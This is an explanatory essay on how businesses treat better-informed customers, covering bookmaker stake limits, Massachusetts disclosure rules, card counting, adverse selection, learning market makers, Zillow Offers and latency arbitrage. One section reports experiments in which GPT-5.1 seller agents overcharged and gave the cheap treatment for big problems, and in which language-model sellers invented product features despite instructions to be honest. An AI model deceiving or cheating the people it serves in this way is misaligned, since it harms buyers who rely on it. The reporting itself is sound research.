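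*Massachusetts To Require Operators To Inform Patrons If, Why They Are Limited* (Dorson, 2025) reports that a customer placed 27 parlays, won 24 and stood to collect $934,148 on stakes of $12,950. DraftKings asked to void the parts of the parlays affected by an error, which would have cut the payout to about $84,000 plus $11,500 in returned stakes. Massachusetts refused, partly because commissioners thought DraftKings should have caught the error before taking bets. New Jersey also refused to let DraftKings void affected bets, but Pennsylvania allowed it.

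### The experiment that ended in stake limits

Kaunitz and colleagues did not try to predict football results better than the bookmakers. They assumed that the average odds across many bookmakers were about right and looked for a single bookmaker whose odds were unusually high. Their software collected odds from up to 32 bookmakers and recommended a bet when

highest odds > 1 / (1/average odds − 0.05).

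Average odds of 2.00 on a home win imply a probability of 50%. Subtracting five percentage points leaves 45%, which corresponds to odds of 2.22 (1/0.45), so the software recommends a bet if any bookmaker offers more than 2.22. The subtraction is necessary because bookmakers build a profit margin into their odds. In 479,440 past matches, home and away wins happened three to four percentage points less often than the average odds implied. A home win at average odds of 2.00 therefore has a true probability of about 47%, and a bet at 2.22 has an expected profit of nearly 4%.

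The researchers tested this rule in four stages:

| Stage | Period | Bets | Bets won | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation at closing odds | 2005–2015 | 56,435 | 44.4% | 3.5% |
| Simulation at odds from one to five hours before the match | September 2015–February 2016 | 6,994 | 47.6% | 9.9% |
| Paper trading | March–April 2016 | 407 | 44.5% | 5.5% |
| Real money | April–September 2016 | 265 | 47.2% | 8.5% |

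Luck is unlikely to explain the strategy's returns in the two simulations. The researchers compared them with random bets placed at the best odds available, which lost an average of 3.3% in the first simulation and made 0.2% in the second. The strategy's returns were 10.8 and 4.8 standard deviations higher. The researchers had chosen the figure of 0.05 after trying values from 0.01 to 0.1, which may have inflated the first return, but the second simulation used later matches. The second simulation's higher return is consistent with bookmakers correcting unusual odds as a match approaches, though it could also be because the simulations covered different years.

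In paper trading, a person checked each recommended bet on the bookmaker's website and recorded it without staking money. About 30% of the odds had already changed by then. When the researchers randomly discarded 30% of the matches in their simulation, the strategy stayed profitable. They then started betting real money, $50 at a time, with the software still finding the bets and a person placing them.

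Within a few months, bookmakers were holding some bets for manual inspection, refusing some and accepting others only at a lower stake. Screenshots in the paper show maximum bets of $11.11, $10.45 and $1.25. Kaunitz and colleagues gave up after 265 bets.

Taken alone, the real-money results could be due to luck. Even with paper trading included, random betting would have matched or beaten the 6.2% return on all 672 bets about one time in eleven (p = 0.089), which misses the usual 0.05 standard. The 8.5% return reported for the real-money bets is also doubtful, because the reported profit of $957.50 is only 7.2% of 265 bets at $50 each, and the paper does not explain the difference. The case for the edge depends mostly on the simulations, in which bookmakers accepted every bet.

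### How many bets it takes to recognise skill

A bookmaker that wants to identify skilled customers has the same statistical problem. A $1 bet at odds of 2.30 either makes $1.30 or loses $1, so individual results are far from the average. With a 47.2% chance of winning, the standard deviation of the return is

2.30 × √(0.472 × 0.528) ≈ 1.15 per dollar staked.

After n bets, the standard error of the average return is 1.15/√n. An edge of 8.5% is two standard errors above zero when

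n = (2 × 1.15 / 0.085)² ≈ 730.

At the pace of the real-money experiment, placing 730 bets would take about 14 months. An AI agent that placed 50 bets a day would need about two weeks, but the bookmaker would collect its evidence just as quickly. After 730 bets, about half of bettors with this edge would still have returns below 8.5% because of bad luck.

No single bookmaker saw all 265 bets in the real-money experiment. If ten bookmakers had split them equally, each would have seen about 27, far too few to tell from the bettor's profits whether they were skilled or lucky.

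Profit is an even worse guide to skill when a bookmaker has many customers. Suppose a million people each place 730 bets at odds of 2.30. A thousand of them have an edge of 8.5%, and the rest lose 5% on average. If the bookmaker flags everyone with a return of at least 8.5%, it catches about 500 of the skilled bettors and roughly 640 people who were just lucky.

The bookmaker might accept that many mistakes. A casual customer who stakes $1,000 a year and loses 5% is worth $50. A skilled customer who stakes $50,000 at an edge of 8.5% costs $4,250, as much as 85 casual customers bring in. But the bookmaker would have lost money to the skilled bettors through all 730 bets, so it has good reason to look for earlier signs of skill.

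Closing line value can be a faster test than profit because it does not depend on who wins the match. Suppose a skilled bettor beats the closing odds by an average of 8.5%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points from bet to bet. By the same formula, the test then takes six bets instead of 730, or about 45 if the average is only 3%. The ten-point figure is an assumption, but with an 8.5% average, the standard deviation would have to be more than eleven times as large for closing line value to be as slow a test as profit.

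Bookmakers also look at how customers bet. Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain* reviewed notices that three bookmakers sent to restricted customers in Massachusetts. The reasons included suspected coordinated betting, attempts to exploit delays in live odds, and arbitrage, which means backing every outcome with different bookmakers at odds that guarantee a profit. If two bookmakers each offer 2.10 on opposite sides of a tennis match, a bettor who stakes $100 with each gets back $210 whoever wins. Most of the notices from the bookmaker Fanatics mentioned behaviour that matched "a network of restricted users." A bookmaker may therefore limit someone, perhaps after only a few bets, for betting like customers it has already limited.

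It is not publicly known how much of this work bookmakers have handed over to AI. In April 2025 the Massachusetts Gaming Commission asked them whether they used AI to change stake factors, but it promised to keep their answers confidential. In September 2026, after a New York Times investigation of DraftKings, the commission told its staff to question the company and survey the state's other licensed bookmakers (Tupikova, 2026, *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report*). According to ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI* (2026), the reports about DraftKings concerned the targeting of promotions. DraftKings denies wrongdoing.

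### How many customers bookmakers restrict

Britain has the most detailed figures. In *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK*, Andrew Rhodes (2025), chief executive of the country's Gambling Commission, published 2024 data from some of the largest online bookmakers. They had restricted 643,779 of 14,923,840 active accounts, or 4.31%. The most common restriction was a lower stake factor, which applied to 2.68% of active accounts. The bookmakers had closed 2.23% for commercial reasons, often after cutting the customer's stakes. The rates varied a lot between companies, and several did not close accounts for commercial reasons.

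Most of the cuts were severe. Nearly three in five customers with a lower stake factor could bet less than 10% of the normal maximum, and more than one in five could bet no more than about 1%. (The published percentages add up to slightly more than 100%, so these shares are approximate.)

Winning customers were more likely to face restrictions. Over their lifetime, 46.78% of restricted accounts had made a profit, compared with 25.42% of all active accounts. If those percentages apply to the full totals, bookmakers had restricted about 8% of winning accounts and 3% of losing ones, which makes winners about two and a half times as likely to be restricted. The great majority of winners could still bet normally, but many of them had probably placed only a few bets and been lucky.

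Just over half of the restricted accounts had lost money. Bad luck can explain some of this, since a bettor with an 8.5% edge at odds of 2.30 has about a 23% chance of being behind after 100 bets. An arbitrage bettor may lose at one bookmaker while winning slightly more at another. Bookmakers also have reason to restrict some unskilled customers, such as those who exploit bonuses, and they will misjudge others. The British data do not separate these explanations.

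The Massachusetts regulator looked for a direct link between betting limits and skill by asking bookmakers for the stake factor and closing line value of every customer whose limit differed from the default. Customers who consistently beat the closing odds were more likely to have lower limits, and those who did not were more likely to have higher ones. The staff memo does not report how strong the link is and acknowledges that other factors probably matter too. Customers with raised limits were also far more likely to have VIP status. CBS News' *Online betting companies lavish losers with rewards while capping winners* (2026) describes the same contrast, with extravagant perks for some customers who lose large sums.

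On 10 December 2024, bookmakers were limiting 0.64% of accounts in the state. About 70% of those customers could bet less than a quarter of the default maximum. When the commission checked the same accounts about six months later, most stake factors had not changed, even where closing line value had changed substantially.

A bookmaker has little reason to review old restrictions. Restoring a skilled bettor's limits could cost it thousands of dollars, while restoring a casual customer's would usually earn it much less. A bettor who was restricted for using a winning method may therefore still be unable to bet more than a few dollars months after the method stops working.

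The Massachusetts rate is not directly comparable with the British one because the British figure covers closures and other restrictions over a full year, while the Massachusetts figure counts lower limits on a single day. Massachusetts also asked for the number of registered customers, which probably includes many who no longer bet, whereas Britain counted only active accounts.

Surveys of bettors produce much higher numbers. Racing Post's *Betting account restrictions on the rise* reports on a survey of almost 10,000 British bettors. In the previous 12 months, 31.9% had faced restrictions on at least one account, up from 25.6% in the first survey in 2023. Including earlier restrictions, 43.6% had been restricted.

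Much of the gap arises because the regulator's figures are based on accounts, while the survey's are based on people. Someone with nine accounts, one of them restricted, adds one restricted and eight unrestricted accounts to the regulator's figures but counts as a restricted bettor in the survey. If every account had an independent 4.31% chance of restriction, about 20% of people with five accounts would have at least one restricted, as would about 33% of people with nine. These calculations overstate the effect, because the same skilled people probably get restricted by several bookmakers. But readers of a racing newspaper are also likely to bet more seriously than the average customer, and people with a grievance may be keener to answer. The survey is therefore a better guide to the experience of committed bettors than of the public. Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures*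 similarly suggests that the gap reflects bookmakers' concern with customers they consider well informed.

### What happened when bookmakers had to explain themselves

Regulators have generally let bookmakers choose their customers. Rhodes wrote that British bookmakers don't have to serve everyone and that "being a successful bettor is not a protected characteristic in discrimination law." The law firm Ifrah Law pointed out that Massachusetts rules set no minimum or maximum bet unless the state's commission orders otherwise. DraftKings' own rules there let it limit individual customers.

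Bettors object that this is unfair to people who have broken no rules. In comments to the Massachusetts commission, one bettor described winning through specialised knowledge and statistical models, and said some platforms would not accept bets of more than $5 (New England Public Media, 2024). Kaunitz and colleagues compare the practice to bait advertising, in which a shop promotes a product it does not intend to sell. They want governments to stop bookmakers from discriminating against winners or make them publicly admit that they do.

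Regulators also worry that some restricted customers may turn to illegal bookmakers, and that others may use several accounts to hide who is betting, which Rhodes warns can undermine controls against crime and consumer harm.

Bookmakers mainly defend limits by saying they limit few people, and mostly for good reason. Companies put the share of limited bettors at about 1%. They told the Massachusetts commission that the vast majority of limits followed violations of their rules, not winning, according to Straight to the Point's *Take It To The Limit*. The small share can also be an argument for disclosure, since bookmakers that limit so few people should be able to tell them why, according to remarks quoted by the Daily Hampshire Gazette.

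On 1 June 2026, Massachusetts became the first US state to require bookmakers to explain their limits to customers, though bookmakers can still set whatever limits they like. *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You'll Now Know Why* (Edelstein, 2026) describes the requirements. Bookmakers have 48 hours to notify a customer, give a specific explanation and identify the markets affected. They must send another notice each time they lower the limit, and they also had to notify customers they had limited before the rule took effect. The commission can audit the notices, and its staff warned that "due to a business decision" would not be a sufficient explanation.

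The first notices explained little. DraftKings told one customer that it had seen signs of "targeting perceived market inefficiency," which could describe almost any attempt to find good odds. Edelstein (2026), in *Bettors In Massachusetts Start Getting Letters On Why They’re Limited*, noticed that two DraftKings letters mistakenly repeated the same words, so they evidently came from a template. Fanatics was more specific, naming arbitrage, but did not identify the bets behind that conclusion. Several recipients denied doing what the notices described.

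The notices weaken the claim that limits are mainly about misconduct, since skilled bettors look for mispriced odds and can do so without deception. However, recipients who post their letters online are not a random sample, and a more detailed notice could help customers avoid detection by revealing which pattern triggered the limit.

Some bookmakers may have found a way around the rule. The website AlienWP reported that some were closing accounts instead of sending notices. According to the news site Parameter, a commission representative confirmed that the rule covers limits but not closures, and the commission had no plans to reconsider it at its June and July meetings. Neither site establishes how many accounts were closed. If the practice is common, the rule could leave some customers worse off, since even a $5 limit lets them keep betting.

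Bookmakers could react more strongly to stricter rules. Dustin Gouker, a consultant to the commission, expected them to offer fewer markets, worse odds and fewer promotions if the state stopped them from limiting customers. Dorson (2025), in *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited*, reports that Gouker pointed to Illinois, where some bookmakers responded to a tax on each bet by adding surcharges or setting minimum bets. Gouker thought the state should instead allow betting exchanges and prediction markets, where customers trade with one another. An exchange earns fees whoever wins, so it has less reason to turn away skilled customers, although other customers still lose money to them.

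### What casinos did when they could not bar card counters

New Jersey's casinos have shown how businesses respond when they cannot turn away skilled players. In blackjack, the dealer usually plays several rounds before reshuffling, so players can work out what is left from the cards already dealt. Players do better when many tens and aces remain. A two-card 21 is then more likely, and it traditionally pays the player one and a half times the stake, while the player loses only the stake if the dealer gets one. The dealer must also keep drawing on 16 or less, and is more likely to go over 21 when many high cards remain.

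Card counters keep a running tally, commonly adding one for each low card and subtracting one for each ten or ace. They bet more when the tally is high compared with the number of cards left. Suppose the player has a 1% advantage in 20 hands out of 100 and a 1% disadvantage in the other 80. Someone who bets $10 on every hand expects to lose $6. A counter who bets $100 on the good hands and $10 on the others expects to make $12.

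In 1979 the Resorts International casino in Atlantic City barred Kenneth Uston, a well-known card counter, from its blackjack tables. New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled in *Uston v. Resorts International Hotel* (1982) that the casino could not bar him for counting cards. State law gave the Casino Control Commission exclusive authority over the rules of casino games, including how people could play them, and the Commission had no rule against card counting. The court did not decide whether the Commission could lawfully introduce one.

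The regulator did not ban counters, but it let casinos protect themselves by using more decks, which makes each dealt card less informative, or by reshuffling sooner. They could also reshuffle when a suspected counter raised a bet. If earlier shuffling leaves only five good hands in 100, the counter in the example goes from an expected gain of $12 to an expected loss of $4.50.

But shuffling takes time, and if a table deals a tenth fewer hands, the casino earns about a tenth less from everyone who plays there. Casinos in Nevada can generally ask card counters to leave, so they can avoid that loss by removing one person.

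New Jersey later allowed casinos to lower the maximum bet for counters too. A $10 limit turns the expected gain of $12 into an expected loss of $6 without slowing the game for other players. Much like a stake factor, the limit lets counters play but keeps them from betting enough to profit. A ban on excluding skilled customers therefore does little to help them if the business can still limit their bets.

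Some Australian racing rules directly regulate bet size. In the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2025), a commissioner asked about this approach, which she described as requiring bookmakers to keep minimum and maximum bet limits consistent. Gouker replied that bookmakers would react and might make their product worse for casual bettors. He also mentioned card counters and said that most players limited by casinos were told why.

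The history of blackjack in New Jersey partly supports his warning. Casinos there responded to card counters with changes that affected everyone at the table, but they kept offering the game. A casino can work out in advance how much an extra deck or an earlier shuffle will reduce a counter's advantage, because the cards follow known probabilities. A bookmaker can't do the same calculation for a bettor who knows more about a team than it does, so it would find it harder to protect itself without offering everyone worse odds or dropping the market.

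## How losing to better-informed traders drives others out of a market

A bookmaker knows who its customers are and can restrict the ones who win. A market maker on a stock exchange usually can't, because orders arrive anonymously. It has to offer everyone the same prices, and those prices must cover its losses to better-informed traders. Everyone else pays for these losses, and some may decide that trading is no longer worth the cost.

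### How a market maker covers its losses

In 1985 the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed how large a market maker's spread has to be. Suppose an asset is equally likely to turn out to be worth 0 or 100. A share m of traders already know its value, so they buy if it is 100 and sell if it is 0. The others trade for other reasons, such as needing cash, and are equally likely to buy or sell. The market maker knows m but cannot tell the two groups apart.

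If the asset is worth 100, the next order is a purchase with probability m + (1 − m)/2, or (1 + m)/2. If it is worth 0, only uninformed traders buy, and the probability is (1 − m)/2. Both values were equally likely beforehand, so after a purchase the chance that the asset is worth 100 is (1 + m)/2. The market maker breaks even if it sells at

100 × (1 + m)/2 = 50 + 50m.

By the same reasoning, it breaks even if it buys at 50 − 50m, so the spread is 100m. A market maker with a narrower spread would lose money, and rivals would undercut one with a wider spread.

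With m = 0.1, ten out of 100 traders know the value, and the market maker sells at 55 and buys at 45. The ten informed traders gain 45 each and the other 90 lose an average of 5 each, so the total gain and the total loss are both 450. An uninformed trader's average loss is half the spread, or 50m, as the algebra in *The Privacy Subsidy in Market Microstructure* (2026) confirms.

Uninformed traders accept that loss if they need the trade badly enough. Suppose trading is worth at most 15 to each of them. They leave once the loss, 50m, exceeds 15, or when m exceeds 0.3. The market maker would then face only people who know the value, and would have to sell at 100 and buy at 0. Nobody gains from trading at those prices, so the market closes.

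This kind of edge can end suddenly. With 100 traders and m at 0.3, the informed traders make 1,050 in total. If one more trader learns the value, m rises to 0.31, the remaining uninformed traders leave, and the informed traders make nothing.

The market can also close at a lower m if some uninformed traders have less need to trade than others. Suppose 20 traders know the value, 40 would pay up to 15 to trade, and 40 would pay only up to 8. At first m is 0.2 and trading costs 10, so the traders who would pay only 8 leave. That raises m to a third and the cost to 16.7, which is more than the remaining uninformed traders would pay, so they leave too. Casual bettors in a horse-racing pool face a similar choice when a growing share of the money comes from skilled bettors.

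Informed orders also help the market maker correct its prices, just as skilled bets help a bookmaker. With m = 0.1, a single purchase raises the chance that the asset is worth 100 from 50% to 55%, and the market maker raises its selling and buying prices to about 60 and 50 for the next customer. In *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability*, Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin (2026) simulated market makers that learn from experience. Informed orders hurt them most when few traders were informed. As the share of informed traders grew, the market makers' profits tended to rise, though unevenly, because trading brought prices closer to the asset's true value. Uninformed traders in the simulation trade less when the spread is wide, but past losses never make them leave the market permanently.

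### Used cars and the no-trade theorem

In 1970 George Akerlof described a similar collapse in the market for used cars, where sellers know more than buyers. Suppose every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, and the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. Both sides could gain from the sale of any car, but buyers cannot see how good a car is. At a price of $6,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $3,000 to their owners and $4,500 to buyers, so buyers refuse to pay $6,000. If the price falls to $4,000, owners of the better cars stop selling, and the remaining cars are worth an average of only $3,000 to buyers. At any price, the cars offered are worth less to buyers on average than the price, so no cars sell.

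The collapse depends on how much buyers and sellers could gain from trading. If the cars were worth more than twice as much to buyers as to owners, they would all sell. The collapse also requires that owners can keep their cars and that buyers cannot learn whom to trust. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), which tests the idea on people choosing between AI systems, adds that sellers of bad products charge the same price as sellers of good ones, and that the market is so large that buyers learn nothing useful from one purchase about the next. A warranty or a seller's reputation could therefore bring trade back.

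Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a more general result, the no-trade theorem, in 1982. It assumes that people have already made every trade that benefits them for ordinary reasons, such as spreading risk. It also assumes that they are rational, do not enjoy risk, and interpret information in the same way. Finally, it assumes that everyone knows both sides are willing to trade, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Under these assumptions, new private information alone never leads to a trade that makes anyone better off.

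An offer to trade conveys information. If someone offers to sell an asset for 60, a careful buyer wonders what the seller knows and lowers their own estimate of its value. If the buyer still wants the asset, the seller should wonder what the buyer knows. Once each has accounted for the other's willingness to trade, they can no longer both expect to profit.

The Glosten–Milgrom example avoids this result because some people gain up to 15 from trading, whatever the asset is worth. According to *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making* (Onger and Foscari, 2026), earlier models of competing market makers rely on such traders to keep the market open. The paper's own model instead has a trader who knows the asset's exact value but has to trade. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, market makers break even by selling at 75 and buying at 25. When the asset is worth 95, the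 trader buys at 75 and gains 20. When it is worth 60, the trader still buys, because buying at 75 loses 15 and selling at 25 would lose 35. If the trader could stay out when both trades lose money, the market makers would lose money at these prices.

### What happened when language models ran both sides

Many services have the same problem as used cars. A car owner who takes a faulty engine to a garage may not know whether it needs a new part, or whether the mechanic fitted one. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) built small markets of this kind, each with four sellers and four buyers, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play every role.

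Each buyer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the seller can tell which. A thorough treatment costs the seller $6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs $2 and solves only small problems. A solved problem is worth $10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stays out of the market gets $1.60. Sellers post a price for each treatment, and buyers choose a seller. In the version without rules, a seller can give the cheap treatment for a big problem and charge the higher price.

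When the agents met only once, this market collapsed. Sellers with no particular objective asked an average of about $5 for the cheap treatment and $8 for the thorough one. At those prices, an honest seller would have left buyers with $3.50 on average, well above $1.60. But a buyer who expects to be charged the higher price for the cheap treatment expects to lose $3, and no buyer chose a seller. The buyers were right, since all of these sellers intended to cheat this way, as did sellers told to maximise their own payoff.

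Two changes brought buyers back. When sellers had to solve the problem, every buyer entered, although many sellers still overcharged. When sellers were told to maximise the combined payoff of buyer and seller, nearly every buyer entered, but the sellers charged so little that they lost money.

The buyers were cautious but not especially good at judging sellers' incentives. In another version, sellers had to charge for the treatment they actually gave. Selfish sellers set prices of about $5 for the cheap treatment and $9 for the expensive one. They would have earned $3 on either, so they had no reason to choose the wrong one, but no buyers came. Sellers without an objective set prices of about $4 and $7, which made the cheap treatment more profitable, yet every buyer came.

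Erlei and Meub then let the same agents meet for 16 rounds. In the version without rules, buyers could not identify sellers from one round to the next. The table compares this version with an earlier experiment on people by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

| Sellers | Buyers who traded | Big problems given the cheap treatment | Buyers per active seller | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 73% | 1.5 | $5.35 |
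| GPT-5.1, no objective | 77% | almost 100% | 3.0 | $4.66 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 67% | 100% | 3.2 | $3.95 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 100% | 2% | 3.9 | $4.37 |
| GPT-5.1, combined payoff | 100% | 6% | 3.5 | $3.43 |

Repetition brought buyers back because sellers cut prices in the first few rounds, and most buyers entered once prices were low enough. A low price can make it worthwhile to buy even from a dishonest seller. At $3, a buyer who always gets the cheap treatment still makes $2 on average, which is better than staying out. Prices never fell quite that far, but buyers paid more attention to the price than to the seller's incentives.

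That encouraged sellers to charge low prices but gave them little reason to treat buyers honestly. Buyers could compare prices before choosing, but they discovered a failed treatment only afterwards, and they often went back to sellers who had cheated them. Low prices also made it unprofitable to treat big problems properly. At $4.66, a seller loses $1.34 by doing so and makes $2.66 by giving the cheap treatment instead.

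Letting buyers recognise individual sellers had mixed results. Sellers without an objective cheated somewhat less, and buyers' total earnings over the 16 rounds rose from $103 to $184. With selfish sellers, buyers' earnings fell from $160 to $55, less than the $102 they could have had by staying out of the market. They would have done better to leave, as the traders in Glosten and Milgrom's model do.

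Trade was also much more concentrated than in the human experiment. An active seller served about three of the four buyers on average, compared with one or two among people. Erlei and Meub link this to buyers' focus on low prices. The agents' similarity may also have contributed, because four copies of one model are likely to prefer the same offer. In a real market, the same concentration could drive out honest sellers and the buyers who wanted them.

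Other experiments suggest that dishonest sellers have to face a penalty. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that language models competing to sell products invented features in 63% to 80% of cases despite instructions to be honest. They did this much less often when complaints reduced their sales and a reminder prompted them to reconsider after their rating fell. Stating the rule in the prompt did not change their reasoning in the same way.

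A deposit works more like a warranty. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, let sellers running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, post a deposit that they would lose if a buyer successfully challenged a false description. The sellers misrepresented quality less than when only their reputation was at stake. But someone has to check the product after the sale, which is difficult for medical or financial advice.

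### Market makers that learn from experience

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, market makers know how many informed traders they face, and competition removes the market makers' profit. *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) tests what happens when market makers have to learn by trial and error. Two programs sell an asset worth either 0 or 4, using Q-learning, the method that Dou and colleagues gave their informed traders. Customers are more likely to buy when the asset is worth 4. The programs serve a million customers one after another, and the researchers repeated the experiment 1,000 times.

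The asset is worth 2 on average, and the break-even price is 2.68 because the extra 0.68 is needed to cover losses to better-informed traders. The programs learned to charge enough to cover those losses, but they settled on a much higher average price of 4.97. They were not colluding by threatening to punish price cuts, because they had no access to past prices and so could not respond to a rival's cut.

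The programs stopped undercutting each other because the benefit was hard to detect. If both charge 5, each makes an average of 0.30 per customer. If one cuts its price to 4.90, it takes all the sales and makes an average of 0.59. But the profit from a single customer varies a lot, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. (The paper gives 1.71, but that figure belongs to its version without informed demand.) By the earlier formula for recognising a skilled bettor, a program would need roughly 85 trials at 4.90 to be reasonably sure that price was better.

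The programs did most of their experimenting early. Prices stabilised after about 20,000 customers, and the published settings imply that each program would then try any given price at random only about 18 more times. A program facing a rival whose price stayed fixed at 5 learned to undercut it after about 46,000 customers. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026), the researchers' summary of the work, suggests that learning to compete fully could take billions of trades.

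Such a markup would drive uninformed traders out sooner. In the example where trading is worth at most 15 to them, a markup of 5 on each price makes them leave once m exceeds 0.2 instead of 0.3. The programs also raised prices faster than they lowered them. When Colliard and colleagues made the asset's value more variable, which increased the danger from informed customers, prices rose within a few hundred customers, but prices did not change when they made it less variable. Adding more competing programs did reduce the markup.

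How much market makers overcharge depends on how they learn. Onger and Foscari studied algorithms that satisfy a stricter condition, "no internal regret." Over a long period, such an algorithm could not have done noticeably better by replacing every use of one price with another. They proved that, under certain conditions, the average behaviour of these algorithms approaches the break-even prices as the smallest allowed price step shrinks. However, the trader in their model always has to trade, so customers cannot leave the market.

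A market maker can also lose to a better-informed competitor. If one market maker can predict the next price movement, it can avoid trades that are about to lose money, leaving more of them to the others. Oberle, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information*, trained groups of two to four market makers and found that the less-informed ones kept their spreads about the same or narrowed them in every case. Widening their spreads to cover these losses would have lost them too much business, because the informed market maker offered better prices. The informed market maker also took a larger share of the profits.

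If real markets work this way, a stable spread can hide pressure on some market makers to leave the market. The simulation cannot show whether they would leave, because it fixes the number of market makers. It also includes a background supply of offers that absorbs some of the bad trades.

### Why Zillow stopped buying homes

Zillow, a US property website, left a market in which the people selling to it may have known more than it did. Its Zillow Offers business, which started in 2018, bought homes with quick cash offers, renovated them and resold them. On 2 November 2021 Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It had written down the value of its unsold homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for.

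Zillow bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The write-down was about $31,000 per home bought. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reported that the company planned to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. Relative to that price, Zillow had overpaid by very roughly 8%.

Companies that make instant offers for homes, often called iBuyers, earned a spread of about 5%, according to Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022) in *Why is Intermediating Houses So Difficult*. With that spread, a company that pays 8% too much loses money on a typical home even before paying for renovation.

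Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the failure of its home-buying business on forecasting, saying that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated." ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the company found it too hard to predict prices six months or more ahead. An error in forecasting prices across the whole market would cause losses even if homeowners knew nothing that Zillow didn't.

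Adverse selection can cause losses even when a company's estimates are right on average. Suppose half of its offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. If every owner accepts, the errors cancel out. If all the owners with high offers accept but only half of those with low offers do, the company overpays by about $6,700 per purchase on average.

Homeowners probably know things about their homes that iBuyers don't, such as a damp basement or a noisy neighbour that a pricing formula may miss. Zhang, Lu and Gui point out in *iBuyer vs Agent* that quick offers leave no time for a thorough inspection, so the buyer has to rely partly on what the owner reports. Buchak and colleagues found that iBuyers chose places where homes sell quickly and automated valuations are accurate, as a company worried about adverse selection would. Matvos named Phoenix and Atlanta as examples in *iBuyers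 use data to buy houses and turn a profit* (Vanek Smith and Ma, 2021).

This research shows that adverse selection is a real danger for such companies, but it doesn't show how much of Zillow's loss adverse selection caused. According to Stanford's business school, where two of the researchers work, the data run from 2013 to 2018, the year Zillow Offers began.

There is less evidence that falling demand was responsible. Revenue from homes sold through Zillow Offers was more than six times its level in the same quarter of 2020. It was below the company's forecast, but Zillow attributed the shortfall to a lack of capacity to renovate and resell homes, which delayed some sales. Newsday's *Zillow to close its home-flipping division, lay off 25% of staff* reports that Zillow had paused purchases two weeks earlier because of shortages of labour and supplies. These are the company's own explanations,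 and demand may still have been weaker than it expected when it set its offers. That would be another forecasting error, but it would not mean that demand had fallen.

Forecasting error and adverse selection can also reinforce each other. If a model overestimates prices across a city, owners who compare the offer with an estate agent's estimate will be especially keen to accept. Zillow's rapid buying is consistent with this, but the company was also trying to expand. A better test, which Zillow's announcement doesn't provide, would compare the homes it bought with those whose owners rejected its offers. If its estimates were equally too high for both groups, the problem was forecasting, but if they were too high by more for the homes it bought, owners' better information probably added to the loss.

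The published evidence best supports forecasting error as the explanation for Zillow's losses, and adverse selection probably made them worse. Zillow could have protected itself from both by offering less for every home, but it would then have had fewer homes to buy, and a larger share of them would have had hidden problems. Most owners can sell through an agent instead, and those with nothing to hide have the least reason to accept a low offer.

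## Races to be fastest and what they cost

A market maker can also lose money on news that everyone sees at once, if another trader trades at the market maker's old price before it can post a new one. Profiting this way is called latency arbitrage, and the traders who do it compete almost entirely on speed.

### One out-of-date price

Futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, trade in Chicago. A fund that holds the shares in the index trades on exchanges near New York, and its price should follow the price of the futures. Say the fund is worth $100 a share and a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at $100.01. The futures price then jumps, and the fund is now worth $100.05 a share. Until the market maker withdraws its offer, anyone who accepts it makes 4 cents a share, or $40 for all 1,000.

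The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, while rival firms send orders to buy at $100.01. If the cancellation arrives first, the rivals get nothing. If a rival's order arrives first, the market maker loses $40 and receives a message from the exchange saying it was too late to cancel.

One firm wins even when all the firms are equally fast, because the exchange handles messages one at a time. If six firms react at the same instant and one of them owns the offer, the owner tries to cancel it while the other five try to take it. The owner has only one chance in six of being first. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) therefore attributes the race to the design of exchanges.

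### Why spending rises to meet the prize

The $40 stays the same however quickly a firm reaches the offer. An ordinary edge shrinks as more firms compete for it, but another firm joining a speed race only lowers the others' chances of winning the same prize.

If the fund's price goes out of date like this 250 times a day, the $40 prizes add up to $2.5 million over a year of 250 trading days. For the market maker, avoiding a $40 loss counts as winning $40. A fast connection costs each firm $400,000 a year, and equally fast firms win equally often. With six firms, each wins about $417,000 a year and keeps $17,000 after costs. A seventh firm would reduce each firm's winnings to about $357,000, so it stays out. Together, the six firms spend $2.4 million a year to compete for $2.5 million.

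Then a faster connection becomes available for $600,000. The first firm to buy it wins every race and makes $1.9 million, while the other five each lose the $400,000 they spent. They have to buy the faster connection too or leave. If all five do buy it, each of the six firms loses $183,000 a year, so two eventually drop out. The remaining four each win $625,000 and keep $25,000. Total spending is again $2.4 million, and the prize is still $2.5 million.

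*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm has to invest in speed even though all would be better off if none did. Ordinary investors pay for the race through wider spreads. If investors trade a billion shares of the fund each year, the $2.5 million comes to a quarter of a cent per share.

Firms spend the full value of the prize on the race only if new firms can enter freely. A few firms that control the best sites beside an exchange, for example, could keep part of the prize as profit.

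### Opportunities became shorter but not less profitable

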